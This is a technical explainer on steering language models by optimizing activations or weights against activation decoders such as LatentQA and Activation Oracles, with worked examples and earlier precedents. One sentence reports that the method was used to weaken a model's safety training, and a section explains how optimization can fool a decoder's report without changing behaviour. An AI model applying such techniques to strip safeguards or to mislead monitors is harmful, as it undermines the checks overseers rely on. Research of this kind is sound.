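# Steering and editing language models through activation decoders

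## What an activation decoder is, and three ways to use one for control

An activation decoder is a language model that takes the internal activations of another language model as input and describes them, or answers questions about them, in ordinary words. Researchers have built such decoders since 2024, mostly for inspection. An investigator can ask what a model represents about its user, or what kind of reply is coming, instead of reading long lists of numbers. An engineer can also use a decoder to control the inspected model (the *target model* from here on). The engineer picks a question and a desired answer, changes the target model until the decoder gives that answer, and hopes that the target model's behaviour has changed too.

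*LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2024) illustrates the idea with an assistant that ends up choosing a vegan dish. A user asks for a dinner suggestion, and the assistant would normally suggest steak. The decoder receives the target model's activations on the user's request, plus the question "What will the assistant recommend?", and answers "a meat dish". Suppose we want that answer to be "a vegan dish" instead. The question and the wanted answer together are the *control target*, and the user's request, which supplies the activations, is the *stimulus*.

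### Activations and direct steering

A language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, and sends these vectors through a stack of layers. In Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, each vector has 2,048 numbers. A layer has two working parts. Attention moves information between tokens, and a small network called an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms each token's vector separately. Neither part overwrites what was there before. Each *adds* its output to the vector, so that, leaving out some rescaling, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write a layer as

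h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + Attn_ℓ(h_{ℓ−1}) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

where ℓ is the number of the layer and h′_ℓ is the sum just after the attention part has made its contribution. This running total is the *residual stream*, and its value for one token at one layer is what "activation" will mean here.

The additive design has a practical consequence. The later layers work from the running total, whatever it happens to contain, so anyone with access to the model's internals can add a vector of their own halfway up, and everything above will compute with it. That is *direct steering*:

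h′ = h + αv

Here h is the original activation, v is a vector that represents the wanted behaviour, and α sets the strength. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) describes three steps: identify a concept, compute a vector for it, and add the vector at chosen layers while the model generates text. This procedure doesn't change the model's weights or use a decoder.

The vector v usually comes from a subtraction. In its simplest form an engineer runs two contrasting prompts through the model, "Love" and "Hate" say, and takes the difference between the activations. One pair of prompts differs in all sorts of accidental ways, though, so it is safer to average over many. For the dinner example, that means collecting requests for recipes, each with one reply that recommends a vegan dish and one reply that doesn't, recording the activations for all the replies at one layer, and computing

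v = (average activation with the behaviour) − (average activation without it)

This is the *difference-of-means direction*. In the notation of *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026), a positive α steers towards the behaviour and a negative α away from it. The choice of examples also affects how well the vector works. *Sweep Less, Steer More* cites an earlier finding that vectors computed from multiple-choice answers transferred only to a limited extent to open-ended writing. But free-text replies have no single answer token whose activations one can record, so one has to combine the activations of the whole reply.

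The size of α also needs a yardstick, because activations differ in length from model to model. Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, scales the steering vector to the length of the activation it modifies, so that α = 1 adds a vector exactly as long as the activation itself. (That is a big push, and it is the strength that Vitenko used on Qwen3-1.7B.)

Direct steering takes little compute and reliably shifts things like refusal and style, but Barez and colleagues warn that a direction that works for one kind of text or task may fail on another. Each new behaviour also needs its own set of examples. To find a difference-of-means direction that would make a reasoning model double-check itself less, Vitenko used 297 correct solutions, recording one position in each just before the model wrote "Wait" and another just before an ordinary step. A decoder might let researchers write a sentence instead of collecting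 such examples. Someone has to train the decoder first, but Pan and colleagues trained theirs once and used it for every reading and control task they tried.

### How a decoder takes in an activation

A language model takes text as input, so researchers need a way to give it an activation. They usually write a prompt that contains a placeholder token followed by a question. While the decoder processes this prompt, they either replace the vector it computed at the placeholder's position with the activation or add the activation to that vector. Attention then carries information from that position to later tokens, so the decoder's answer can depend on the activation.

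The simplest decoder is the target model itself, with no further training. This is called *self-interpretation*. *SelfIE* (Chen, Vondrick and Mao, 2024) uses the fact that chat models can already summarize a passage on request, and puts an activation where the passage would be. Its prompt for LLaMA-2-70B-Chat repeats a placeholder five times and asks for a summary of the message, and the method overwrites the placeholders with the activation at layer 3. On questions about the state of objects in a text-based game, the resulting descriptions recovered 60–80% of the information, about as much as a simple linear classifier trained on 100 labelled samples. One problem is that the model tends to add details of its own. If the description reads "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction", perhaps the activation held only "Mount Everest" and the model added the rest. Chen and colleagues therefore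 compare each word's probability with and without the inserted activation. Patchscopes, another untrained method from the same year, works in much the same way. A second problem is harder to remove. Barez and colleagues point out that the inserted vector can push the model into internal states that never occur on ordinary text, where its descriptions may distort or lose what the activation contained.

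LatentQA, from December 2024, addresses this by training the decoder. The decoder begins as a copy of the target model, and Pan and colleagues fine-tune it on activations paired with questions and answers about them. In one training example, the target model has been told to imitate a pirate and is asked "What color is the sky?" The decoder receives the activations from that question and has to answer that the assistant will speak like a pirate. In their main experiments, on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, they take activations from layer 15 of the target and insert them at layer 0 of the decoder, so that all of the decoder's layers can process them. When asked to name a country's currency from the activations of a phrase about that country, the trained decoder was right 86.9% of the time, compared with 24.3% for Patchscopes. Across six tasks of this kind, the trained decoder's accuracy was higher by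 an average of 38.2 percentage points.

Activation Oracles, from December 2025, are the same idea with broader training. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, used about a million examples, which mix LatentQA's questions with yes/no classification and with a task of predicting the text just before or after the activations. Their prompt gives the layer number, then one placeholder per activation (an ordinary question mark), then the question. They add the activation to the decoder's own vector at that position, where LatentQA replaces it:

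h′ᵢ = hᵢ + ‖hᵢ‖ · vᵢ / ‖vᵢ‖

In this formula, vᵢ is the incoming activation, not a steering vector. It is scaled to the length of the vector it is added to, so only its direction gets through. Replacing that vector instead had caused trouble in training. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) reports that the length of the vectors at these positions grew by about five orders of magnitude. The oracle and its target share nearly all their weights, because Karvonen and colleagues trained only a low-rank adapter (LoRA), a small set of extra weights added to a frozen model. The oracles did well against other tools for looking inside models, but on some tasks those tools did poorly. On models with a secret word that they must never say, the oracle named the word 21% of the time, while the best competing tool of this kind managed 4%. Karvonen and colleagues say that their oracles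 often guess wrong and were not trained to express uncertainty.

*Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) instead passes activations to the decoder through a small trained adapter between the two models. The adapter converts an activation into several "soft tokens" (vectors that the decoder can process like words) and places them before the question. Some decoders take no question. One is the *natural language autoencoder* (NLA), which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. It pairs a verbalizer, which writes a free-form description of an activation, with a *reconstructor*, which turns that description back into an activation. Both parts train together to recover the original activation.

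### Three uses for control

The most direct use treats the decoder as a loss function, the quantity that training tries to make small. The engineer fixes the question and the wanted answer, and measures how improbable the decoder finds that answer given the current activation h:

L(h) = −log p(answer | h, question)

The decoder is a chain of smooth operations, so one can compute the gradient of L with respect to h, which gives the small change in the activation that would most raise the probability of "a vegan dish". One makes that change, recomputes the gradient, and repeats. This can produce a modified activation, or one can carry the gradient back into the layers that produced h and change their weights. Pan and colleagues define their method as a gradient on activations, but in practice they use it to update the weights, which produces a new version of the target model.

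The answer is fixed beforehand, and the decoder only assigns it a probability, which varies smoothly with h and so has an ordinary gradient. If the decoder had to write the answer itself, it would make a discrete choice at every word, and an ordinary gradient can't pass through those choices.

The second use treats the decoder as a selector or a reward, which requires only its text, not its gradient or access to its internals. An engineer reads the descriptions, finds the layer and token where something unwanted appears, and edits there. In the version that Chen and colleagues call Supervised Control, the engineer takes a vector whose description is the wanted text and trains one layer to output that vector in place of the old one. The loss is the squared distance between the layer's output and that vector, so training computes a gradient only inside that layer. In their Reinforcement Control,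 a person or another model scores each description, and the layer learns to produce activations whose descriptions score well. For the dinner request, the scorer would reward descriptions that mention lentils and penalize those that mention steak.

The third use edits the decoder's text. This requires a way to turn text back into activations, which the reconstructor in an NLA provides. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried it on Claude Opus 4.6 as it completed a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". At the line break, the NLA's explanation mentioned a rabbit. They rewrote the explanation to be about a mouse (changing "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese"), ran both versions through the reconstructor, and subtracted one output from the other. The difference is a steering vector, which is then used for direct steering at a single token. When the steering was strong enough, the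 model stopped rhyming on "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The steering succeeded only about half the time, and some of the verses were odd.

Vitenko extended the same method by editing explanations at 35 points in a single solution. Each edit replaced a prediction of doubt with a prediction that the derivation continues, and he averaged the differences into one fixed direction. Adding this direction at paragraph breaks cut Qwen3-1.7B's token use on GSM8K, a test of school-level word problems, by 45.8% and lowered its accuracy by 0.82 percentage points. Neither half of the NLA runs while the model is working, because the decoder is needed only to create the direction.

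Only the first of the three methods needs a differentiable decoder. It is also the only one in which an optimizer works directly on the decoder's internal computations, which affects how much we should trust the result.

### A changed report and a changed model

Suppose the engineer runs the first procedure on the dinner request and succeeds, so the decoder now answers that the assistant will recommend a vegan dish. When the assistant writes its reply, it may suggest a lentil curry, or it may still suggest steak.

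Nothing in the procedure rules out the steak, because the optimizer's only feedback was the decoder's answer. The decoder and the upper layers of the target model start from the same activation but compute different functions of it. LatentQA feeds the activation from layer 15 into the bottom of a fine-tuned copy of the target, while the target itself passes it to layer 16. The two should mostly agree on activations from ordinary text, because the decoder was trained to produce that agreement. But the optimizer is not limited to such activations, and it may find one that changes the decoder's answer without changing the reply. This report calls this failure *decoder exploitation*.

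The decoder may also base its answer on the user's prompt rather than the model's plans. Barez and colleagues report that existing decoders often reconstruct the original prompt from the activations and infer an answer from that. Such a decoder would predict a vegan dish whenever the activation suggested that the user had asked for one. Editing the activation to change that answer might still change the dinner, because the target model's output also depends on how it represents the request, but the engineer meant to change the model's plan.

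The opposite mismatch can also occur, where the model suggests a lentil curry but the decoder still predicts meat. An engineer who relied on the decoder alone would then discard an edit that had worked. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes what an activation contains from what an oracle can verbalize, and finds that fine-tuned oracles can have blind spots for particular concepts.

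Pan and colleagues argue in the opposite direction that, because steering through their decoder changes what the model does, the decoder must be reading the concept more or less correctly. This is reasonable, but it depends on their having scored the target model's own outputs. The rabbit experiment also did this, since it measured success by the word at the end of the couplet. For the dinner request, someone has to check what the assistant recommends.

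## Optimizing an activation until the decoder gives the wanted answer

For the dinner request, the optimization goes like this:

1. Choose a stimulus, here the user's request for a dinner suggestion.
2. Run it through the target model and record the activations at one layer, layer k. This gives one vector per token.
3. Write the control target: the question "What will the assistant recommend?" and the answer "a vegan dish".
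4. Insert the recorded activations into the decoder's prompt, followed by the question and the wanted answer, and compute how probable the decoder finds each token of that answer.
5. Differentiate. For every number in every recorded activation, this gives the effect that a small change would have on the probability of the answer.
6. Move the activations a short distance in the direction that makes the answer more probable.
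7. Return to step 4 with the changed activations. Stop when the answer is probable enough, or after a set number of rounds.

Write H for the recorded activations, q for the question and a₁, …, aₙ for the tokens of the answer. The loss is

L(H) = −Σᵢ log p(aᵢ | a₁, …, aᵢ₋₁, q, H)

and each round replaces H with

H − η ∇L(H)

where ∇L(H) is the gradient from step 5 and η is the step size. The weights of both models stay fixed, whereas Pan and colleagues went on to update the target's. The sum over tokens is just the logarithm of the probability of the whole answer, with the sign reversed. Suppose the decoder gives "a" a probability of 0.5, "vegan" 0.02 and "dish" 0.8. The whole answer then has a probability of 0.008 and a loss of 4.83, of which "vegan" alone accounts for 3.91. So most of the pressure falls on the word that matters, at least while the answer is short.

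When the loop ends, the engineer puts the changed activations back into the target model at layer k, and the layers above compute the reply from them. Alternatively, the engineer can subtract the original activation from the changed one to get a steering vector, which can be reused on other prompts. The first option takes a lot of compute, because each round requires one forward and one backward pass through a decoder that may be as large as the target, and each new prompt needs a new optimization. Adding an existing vector takes almost no compute.

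### The decoder's training data

The gradient can only point towards things the decoder has learned to recognize, so the decoder's training data matters. Pan's team used 16,732 items that, like the pirate example, put an instruction before an ordinary prompt. A second language model, OpenAI's o1-preview, wrote questions and answers about how a model given that instruction would behave. For the pirate instruction, one question is "What is the model's goal?" and the answer is "To sail the Seven Seas." The instruction gives the target a goal in 4,670 items and a persona in 3,359. The remaining 8,703 are extractive, meaning the answer is information contained in the instruction.

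Pan and colleagues call these answers pseudo-labels. The second model wrote them from the text of the instruction and could not check them against the activations. A decoder trained on them has learned to recognize the state the target is in when someone has told it to behave a certain way. Raising the probability of "a vegan dish" should therefore push the activations roughly towards the state that an instruction to recommend vegan food would have produced. That is good enough for many purposes, but it is less clear that the decoder has learned the relevant state for a behaviour that arises without any instruction, such as a habit from fine-tuning.

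The activations on the instruction's tokens encode the instruction almost word for word, so a decoder that received them could answer most questions by copying. Pan and colleagues therefore mask these activations. The decoder must instead learn to read the information about the instruction that attention has carried into the activations on the stimulus tokens. Masking also matters for control, because the gradient of a copying decoder would mostly point towards activations that encode the word "vegan", which may have little to do with what the assistant is about to recommend.

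The team chose layer 15 for reading and layer 0 for writing after training decoders with different layer combinations and comparing them. A middle layer plausibly works best for reading because the target model has done little processing beyond the words themselves in its early layers, and in its late layers it is mostly settling the next token. Anyone who uses the decoder for control also has to work with activations from layer 15, because a decoder trained only on those activations gives a meaningful gradient only for them.

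### Three steps worked by hand

A real activation has thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show how the steps behave. Let the activation be h = (0, −1), and let the answer be a single token whose logit (its score before conversion into a probability) is

s = g · h, with g = (1, 2)

At the start s = 0 × 1 + (−1) × 2 = −2. The probability is p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)) = 0.119, so the decoder considers the wanted answer unlikely. The loss is −log p, and its gradient with respect to h works out as

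∇L = −(1 − p) g

With a step size of 0.2, each step adds 0.2 × (1 − p) × g to the activation. The first step adds 0.2 × 0.881 × (1, 2) = (0.176, 0.352).

| Steps taken | Activation h | Logit s | Probability p | Length of gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, −1) | −2.000 | 0.119 | 1.970 |
| 1 | (0.176, −0.648) | −1.119 | 0.246 | 1.686 |
| 2 | (0.327, −0.346) | −0.365 | 0.410 | 1.320 |
| 3 | (0.445, −0.110) | 0.225 | 0.556 | 0.993 |

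After three steps, the wanted answer is more likely than not. The gradient has shrunk to half its original length because it contains the factor (1 − p), which falls as the answer becomes more probable. With a fixed step size, this slows progress considerably. It takes 12 steps in total to pass a probability of 0.9, and about a hundred to reach 0.99.

The activation started with a length of 1, and the total change after three steps has a length of 0.995. The edit is already about as large as the original activation, but the decoder's probability for the wanted answer is only just above 50%. Real activations have far more directions, so the change will usually be smaller relative to the activation, but nothing in the loss keeps it small.

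A real decoder also differs from the example in that it is a deep network, so its gradient g changes direction as the activation moves and has to be recomputed at each step. The example's readout is linear, so the best direction is the same at every point, and repeating the step only determines how far to go.

### Two precedents

Researchers were steering language models with gradients from a second model well before activation decoders existed. *Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019) paired a 345-million-parameter version of GPT-2 with a tiny *attribute model* that scores how well a text fits some property. For topics, the attribute model was only a list of words, and the score was the logarithm of the total probability that GPT-2 gave to those words. For sentiment, it was a one-layer classifier trained on film reviews.

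They optimized the keys and values, which are the stored vectors through which attention lets each new token draw on earlier ones. If H is this stored history and ΔH the change to it, each step was

ΔH ← ΔH + α ∇log p(a | H + ΔH) / ‖∇log p(a | H + ΔH)‖^γ

where a is the wanted attribute. This is the update from the dinner example with a denominator added, which evens out the length of the steps. They took 3 to 10 steps, drew the next token from the altered model, and started again for the token after that.

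Dathathri and colleagues warn that, without some restraint, such steps soon lead to "unrealistic adversarial or fooling examples". They therefore penalized the KL divergence (a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another) between the altered model's next-token probabilities and the original model's, with a weight of 0.01, and blended the two sets of probabilities when drawing the token. Human raters judged the results against unchanged GPT-2 and against an alternative that takes less compute, which is to draw several samples and keep the one that the attribute model scores highest.

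| Method | On the wanted topic | Wanted sentiment | Fluency in the sentiment test (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged GPT-2 | 11.1% | 19.3% | 3.54 |
| Best of several samples | 15.8% | 41.5% | 3.65 |
| Gradient steps | 46.9% | 39.6% | 2.79 |
| Gradient steps, best of several samples | 51.7% | 73.7% | 3.29 |

For topics, nearly all the improvement came from the gradient steps. For sentiment, they did no better than choosing among samples and made the writing noticeably worse, though combining the two methods worked better than either alone. On clickbait style, gradient steps alone scored slightly below unchanged GPT-2 (33.3% against 36.3%). The steps were most effective against hostile prompts. With trigger strings that other researchers had designed to make GPT-2 produce racist text, they cut the share of toxic samples from 63.6% to 4.6%, whereas on three ordinary prompts they cut the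 average only from 10% to about 7%.

An activation decoder can also score samples without any gradient, and given these numbers, I would want to see that baseline next to any claim for the optimization. Sampling ten dinner suggestions and keeping the one the decoder scores highest is a simple method, but it uses activations that the target model produced.

The second precedent is closer to what a decoder does, because the researchers optimized the residual stream itself. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) trained an eight-layer model on lists of moves from 20 million random legal games of Othello, a board game in which players flip each other's discs. The model was never shown the board or the rules, but its top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time.

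To find out whether the model kept track of the board, Li and colleagues trained *probes*, small classifiers that read the state of a square (black, white or empty) from an activation. Linear probes were wrong for more than 20% of squares at every layer. Probes with one hidden layer got this down to 1.7% at the best layer. The researchers then kept the probe fixed and changed the activation instead. They picked a square, wrote down the board B′ on which that square had a different state, and repeated

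x ← x − α ∂L(p(x), B′)/∂x

where x is the activation, p(x) is the probe's output and L is the cross-entropy, the same kind of loss as −log p above. Apart from the probe in place of a decoder, this is the LatentQA step.

One edit was not enough. In one example, they flipped the disc on square C4 at the fifth layer, but the probe found the original colour again one layer later, because the layers above still drew on information from before the edit. So they edited the last position at the fourth layer, let the model compute the next layer, edited again, and continued up to the eighth. After several edits, the later layers stopped restoring the original colour.

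They could score the outcome exactly, since a short program can list the legal moves on any board. They took the model's top N moves, where N is the number of legal moves on the altered board, and counted the illegal moves it included and the legal moves it left out. On 1,000 boards that can occur in play, the average fell from 2.68 errors without the edit to 0.12 with it. On another 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, it fell from 2.59 to 0.06. I find the second result more striking, because no game the model saw could have led to such a position, yet it predicted the legal moves almost without error.

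This is good evidence that pushing an activation until a reader reports something else can really change what a model does. The conditions were kind, though. The probe answers one narrow question, and the behaviour in question depends directly on the answer. There is also a sequel that takes some of the shine off the gradient. *Emergent World Representations* had concluded that the board representation was nonlinear. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that it is linear after all, provided one labels each disc as "mine" or "yours" from the point of view of the player to move, and that adding simple vectors controls the model accurately. The elaborate reader had been compensating for a badly chosen question. (The board representation itself has held up well. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*,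 trained seven language models, among them LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and found similar board features in all of them.)

### Wording the control target

Training labels determine what question a probe answers, but the engineer writes the question for a decoder and so also has to get the wording right.

When the target answer is short, almost all of the loss comes from the word that carries the meaning. With a longer answer, such as "The assistant will warmly recommend a delicious vegan curry", the optimizer can also reduce the loss by making "warmly" and "delicious" more probable. Another option is to maximize the difference between two log-probabilities, log p("a vegan dish") − log p("a meat dish"). Anything that makes both answers more likely, such as a general tendency to reply in that format, then cancels out.

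Using several question-answer pairs makes the result depend less on any one phrasing. The engineer might add "Does the recommended dish contain meat?" with the answer "No", and sum the losses. An activation that satisfies all the pairs is more likely to reflect what they have in common. However, each added pair requires another pass through the decoder, and slightly inconsistent pairs will pull the activation in different directions. Requests can be varied for the same reason. A change that works for one request may depend on details of its wording, so an engineer who wants a reusable steering vector would optimize a single vector δ across many requests to lower Σⱼ L(Hⱼ + δ).

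Rewording the question doesn't help if the decoder can't read the property. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* gives some idea of what Activation Oracles can and can't read. In one test, a model had changed its answer to suit the user and then justified the new answer without mentioning the user. The oracle could not reliably tell this reasoning from reasoning that was not sycophantic. Given a logic puzzle with a key fact missing, it could not identify what the model was confused about. When asked about topics that Chinese models censor, it answered mostly from its own background knowledge. It did better on tasks close to its training, such as predicting neighbouring tokens, and on choosing among several plausible explanations for why a model had backtracked.

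This suggests offering the decoder a choice of answers where possible, and asking questions similar to those in its training. It also suggests recording the target model's activations on the dinner request before any optimization, with and without an explicit instruction to recommend vegan food, to see whether the decoder's answer changes. If it doesn't, there is little reason to trust the gradient of that answer. Because of the blind spots described in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, this check is worth repeating for each concept.

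### Choosing the layer and the tokens

Training determines which layer a LatentQA decoder reads. Activation Oracles are more flexible, because Karvonen and colleagues put the layer number in the prompt. *Building better activation oracles* feeds newer oracles activations from more layers at once, but describes the gain in capability as marginal.

When there is a choice of layer, an early edit leaves more layers to build on the change, but those layers can also undo it, as they did in the Othello model. A late edit is less likely to be undone but may come after the target's answer of steak is already determined. Li and colleagues avoided this trade-off by editing every layer from the fourth upwards, with a separate probe for each. A decoder that reads only one layer can't support that, which I think is an underrated weakness of the method. A decoder that reads several layers might, but one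 would have to test whether its gradients are useful at each layer.

The next choice is which tokens' activations to change. Li and colleagues changed only those at the last position, from which the model predicts the next move. Dathathri and colleagues changed the whole history for their sentiment classifier, but with word lists they found that the text was more fluent when they changed only the five most recent tokens. The Activation Oracles in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* receive one vector for every token of the target's input, so in principle an optimizer could change all of these vectors.

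The argument for restricting the optimization is that it otherwise has too many numbers to adjust. Each vector in Qwen3-1.7B has 2,048 numbers, so a 20-token request gives the optimizer 40,960 numbers with which to make a three-word answer more probable. It could do that in many ways, and only some of them would be related to dinner. Sharing one vector across all the tokens leaves 2,048 numbers, and sharing it across a hundred requests means that it has to work for all of them. However, the target may hold the relevant information at a particular word, such as the name of an ingredient, and a change at the last token alone could then come too late.

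### How far to push

A step size that is too small wastes computation, and one that is too large overshoots the region where the gradient is accurate. Dathathri and colleagues mostly used a step size of 0.01, and raised it to 0.02 or 0.03 for unlikely combinations such as a text about pizza on the topic of space. The larger steps could make the text repetitive, as in a sample that describes a pizza restaurant with "an outdoor space space, according to space listings". The word list contained "space", so repeating the word was an easy way to raise the score. To counter this, they used a smaller step size or applied the changes only for the first 20 tokens.

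Dividing the gradient by its length stops the steps from shrinking. If every step in the worked example had been as long as the first, three steps would have brought the probability to 0.655 instead of 0.556. But because the steps also don't shrink when the answer is already probable, the engineer needs an explicit stopping rule.

It seems better to save the activation at several points during the optimization, generate a reply from each, and choose by the replies, rather than stop once the decoder's answer passes a threshold such as 0.99. By the arithmetic of the worked example, going from 0.9 to 0.99 can take far more steps than reaching 0.9, and there is no particular reason to think the extra steps make a vegan dinner more likely. The answer could also pass the threshold too early. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that oracles can detect subtle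 steering before it shows in the target's text, and a decoder that sensitive may give the wanted answer while the change is still too weak to affect the reply.

One can also limit the size of the change directly, by adding a penalty λ‖δ‖² to the loss or by scaling δ back whenever its length exceeds a chosen maximum. This is meant to keep the edited activation near those the target produces on ordinary text, but it does so only crudely, because a short step in an unusual direction can lead further from them than a long step in a common one.

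With Activation Oracles, the limit has to come from the engineer entirely. Only the direction of the activation reaches the oracle, so the loss depends on h only through u = h/‖h‖. If F(u) is the loss as a function of this direction, the gradient is

∇L(h) = (1/‖h‖) (I − uuᵀ) ∇F(u)

where I is the identity matrix. The factor in the middle removes any part of the gradient that points along h, so every step is at a right angle to the activation. By Pythagoras' theorem,

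‖h − η∇L‖² = ‖h‖² + η²‖∇L‖²

which means that the activation gets a little longer with each step, and the oracle's answer gives no sign of it. The target model does register the difference, because its upper layers add their outputs to a vector that is now longer than usual. A simple fix is to scale the activation back to its original length after every step. If the goal is a steering vector, its strength α then becomes a separate choice, which one has to make by looking at what the target writes.

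The KL penalty from *Plug and Play Language Models* makes more sense on unrelated prompts, where the target's output should stay the same, than on the dinner request. That paper's word-list score was a function of GPT-2's output probabilities, so the optimizer could not improve it without changing the output. An activation decoder reads a middle layer, so its answer can change while the target's output does not. If the loss rewards a new decoder answer and penalizes any change in the target's output on the dinner request, the ideal solution changes only the decoder's answer.

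### Work since LatentQA

Very little published work has tried this version of the method, in which only the activations change. The abstract of LatentQA's ICLR 2026 version claims that the decoder is precise enough to steer the target towards behaviours unseen in training, but those results come from updating weights. The later papers on Activation Oracles are mostly about how well the oracles read activations. In a few small informal trials, vectors optimized against an oracle steered the target for some concepts but did nothing or produced gibberish for others.

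The tools for a proper test already exist. Karvonen and colleagues built their oracles to accept differences between activations as well as activations themselves, so one could optimize a steering vector directly and give the oracle that vector alone. The test would derive two vectors for each of a set of behaviours, one from the oracle's gradient and one from contrasting examples, and score the target model's replies under both at matched strength. Nobody seems to have published this comparison.

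## Training the change into the model's weights

Optimizing an activation on one dinner request changes only the reply to that request. To get an assistant that recommends vegan food to everyone, an engineer can backpropagate the gradient through the activation and update the weights that computed it. Pan and colleagues do this in practice, and the resulting fine-tuned model runs without the decoder after training.

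In one of their illustrations, the question is "What is the LLM's goal?" and the wanted answer is "Promote veganism." With that as the control target, the loop goes like this:

1. Expand the control target into many question-answer pairs. One might ask what the assistant will suggest for dinner, another how it feels about steak.
2. Draw a batch of ordinary instructions to serve as stimuli.
3. Run them through the target model with its current weights and keep the activations at layer 15.
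4. Insert these into the decoder together with the questions, and compute how improbable the decoder finds the wanted answers.
5. Backpropagate through the decoder to the activations, and from there through the lower layers of the target to its weights.
6. Change the target's weights slightly and return to step 2.

The decoder's own weights stay frozen throughout. If θ stands for the target's trainable weights, x for a stimulus and H_θ(x) for the activations that the target computes on it, the loss is

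L(θ) = −Σ log p(a | q, H_θ(x))

summed over the stimuli x and the pairs (q, a). Previously the optimizer could set the activations to anything. Now it can only change θ, and the chain rule gives

∂L/∂θ = Σₜ (∂hₜ/∂θ)ᵀ ∂L/∂hₜ

where hₜ is the activation at token t. The factor on the right is the gradient from the dinner example. The factor on the left measures how much each weight can move that activation.

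The choice of stimuli determines how broadly the change applies. If the batch includes many kinds of instructions, training pushes the model into its "promote veganism" state whatever the request, and it may mention vegan food even in a poem about autumn. An engineer who wants to change only dinner suggestions would do better to train on requests about food.

### How a weight change reaches other prompts

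Take the last matrix W in the MLP of layer 15. For each token, it adds Wm to the residual stream, where m is a vector of activity inside the MLP. Suppose that the decoder has the simple readout from the worked example, with g = (1, 2) and a starting probability of 0.119. One gradient step on W, instead of on the activation, gives

ΔW = η(1 − p) g mᵀ

On another prompt, where the MLP's activity is m′, the activation then changes by

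ΔW m′ = η(1 − p)(m · m′) g

So the update acts like a steering vector along g whose strength depends on the prompt. If m = (1, 0.5) on the training prompt and η = 0.2, the update moves the activation there by (0.220, 0.441). It moves the activation 88% as far on a similar request with m′ = (0.8, 0.6), and not at all on an unrelated one with m′ = (−0.2, 0.4), because that m′ is at a right angle to m.

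Direct steering, by contrast, adds the same v wherever the engineer applies it. Weight training has the advantage that its effect depends on m, so it can confine the change to suitable prompts, but only to the extent that their activity differs from that of other prompts. Two prompts that share a format or a tone will share some of m, so a change trained on one will partly affect the other. A real update alters many matrices at once, and later steps build on earlier ones, but for small steps the same reasoning holds for each matrix.

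### Which layers can learn

Llama-3-8B-Instruct has 32 layers. The activation hₜ at layer 15 depends only on the token embeddings and the layers up to that point. For any weight θ in layers 16 to 32, ∂hₜ/∂θ is therefore zero, so the decoder's loss cannot change those weights. (Some software numbers the layers from 0, which shifts the boundary by one.) Putting trainable LoRA adapters on every layer doesn't help, because an adapter normally starts as a change of zero and stays there without a gradient.

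The upper half of the model must therefore already respond correctly to the new activation. This is a reasonable hope for a behaviour that an instruction can produce, because training imitates the activations that the instruction would have produced, and the upper layers already produce a suitable reply from them.

Even if the imitation succeeds at layer 15, it is incomplete. When the prompt contains a real instruction, attention in the upper layers can read details from the instruction's tokens, which are absent after weight training. A general disposition like a persona may survive this quite well, but an instruction whose exact wording matters probably loses more. And if the upper layers respond to a different feature of the activation than the decoder does, training on the decoder's loss can't correct their behavior.

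One remedy is to add a loss on the model's output, which reaches every layer. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) combined such a loss with a probe's loss to train models to compare numbers. Ordinary fine-tuning removed more than four fifths of seven models' errors. Adding the loss of a probe that read activations 90% of the way up the model, with a weight of only 0.02, removed more than a third of the remaining errors. The probe's loss improved the representation in the layers below it, while the ordinary loss could train the layers above to use that representation. The equivalent for the dinner request would be to mix in some written vegan suggestions. This would give up part of the decoder's advantage, since it was supposed to spare the engineer from collecting examples.

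### The Golden Gate Bridge persona

The best-known demonstration of the method copies Golden Gate Claude, a 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude that turned almost every conversation to the Golden Gate Bridge and sometimes claimed to be the bridge. Pan and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct towards the same persona, which had not appeared in the decoder's training. Their evidence is a set of selected outputs, in which the trained model wrote more fluently than a directly steered version.

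Their project page shows the difference with another persona, a wizard. When asked what colour the sky is, the directly steered model addresses a "Muggle friend", reaches the words "brilliant blue", and then starts repeating words. In the weight-trained model's answer, the wizard waves a wand, says that the sky is blue and casts a spell. When asked how to spend ten dollars, the weight-trained model suggests an enchanted cookie, while the steered model again ends in gibberish. Pan and colleagues call this a qualitative demonstration, and attribute the gap to the fact that the steering method they compared against was designed for binary concepts.

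That explanation may be right, but direct steering also produces gibberish when α is too large. Three personas on three prompts, picked by the method's inventors, are too few to show whether a weaker or better vector would have worked as well. The bridge is still the more interesting case, because the decoder's gradient was informative enough to produce that persona even though few people instruct a model to be a bridge. A wizard was probably close to something in the decoder's training data, which contained thousands of personas.

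Pan and colleagues also used the method to weaken a model's safety training, so it is a dual-use technique.

### Penalizing drift on unrelated text

Nothing in the loss above protects the rest of the model's behaviour. The usual safeguard is a KL penalty like the one in *Plug and Play Language Models*, here measured between a saved copy of the original model and the trained one on some unrelated text U:

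L_total(θ) = L(θ) + β · KL(p_original ‖ p_θ), averaged over U

The penalty grows slowly at first and then fast. Suppose that on an unrelated prompt the original model gives two possible next words probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. If training moves them to 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence is 0.022. If it moves them to 0.3 and 0.7, a shift four times as large, the divergence is 0.339, about 16 times as large. Small side effects therefore add little to the penalty, while bringing up lentils when asked about tax law would add a lot.

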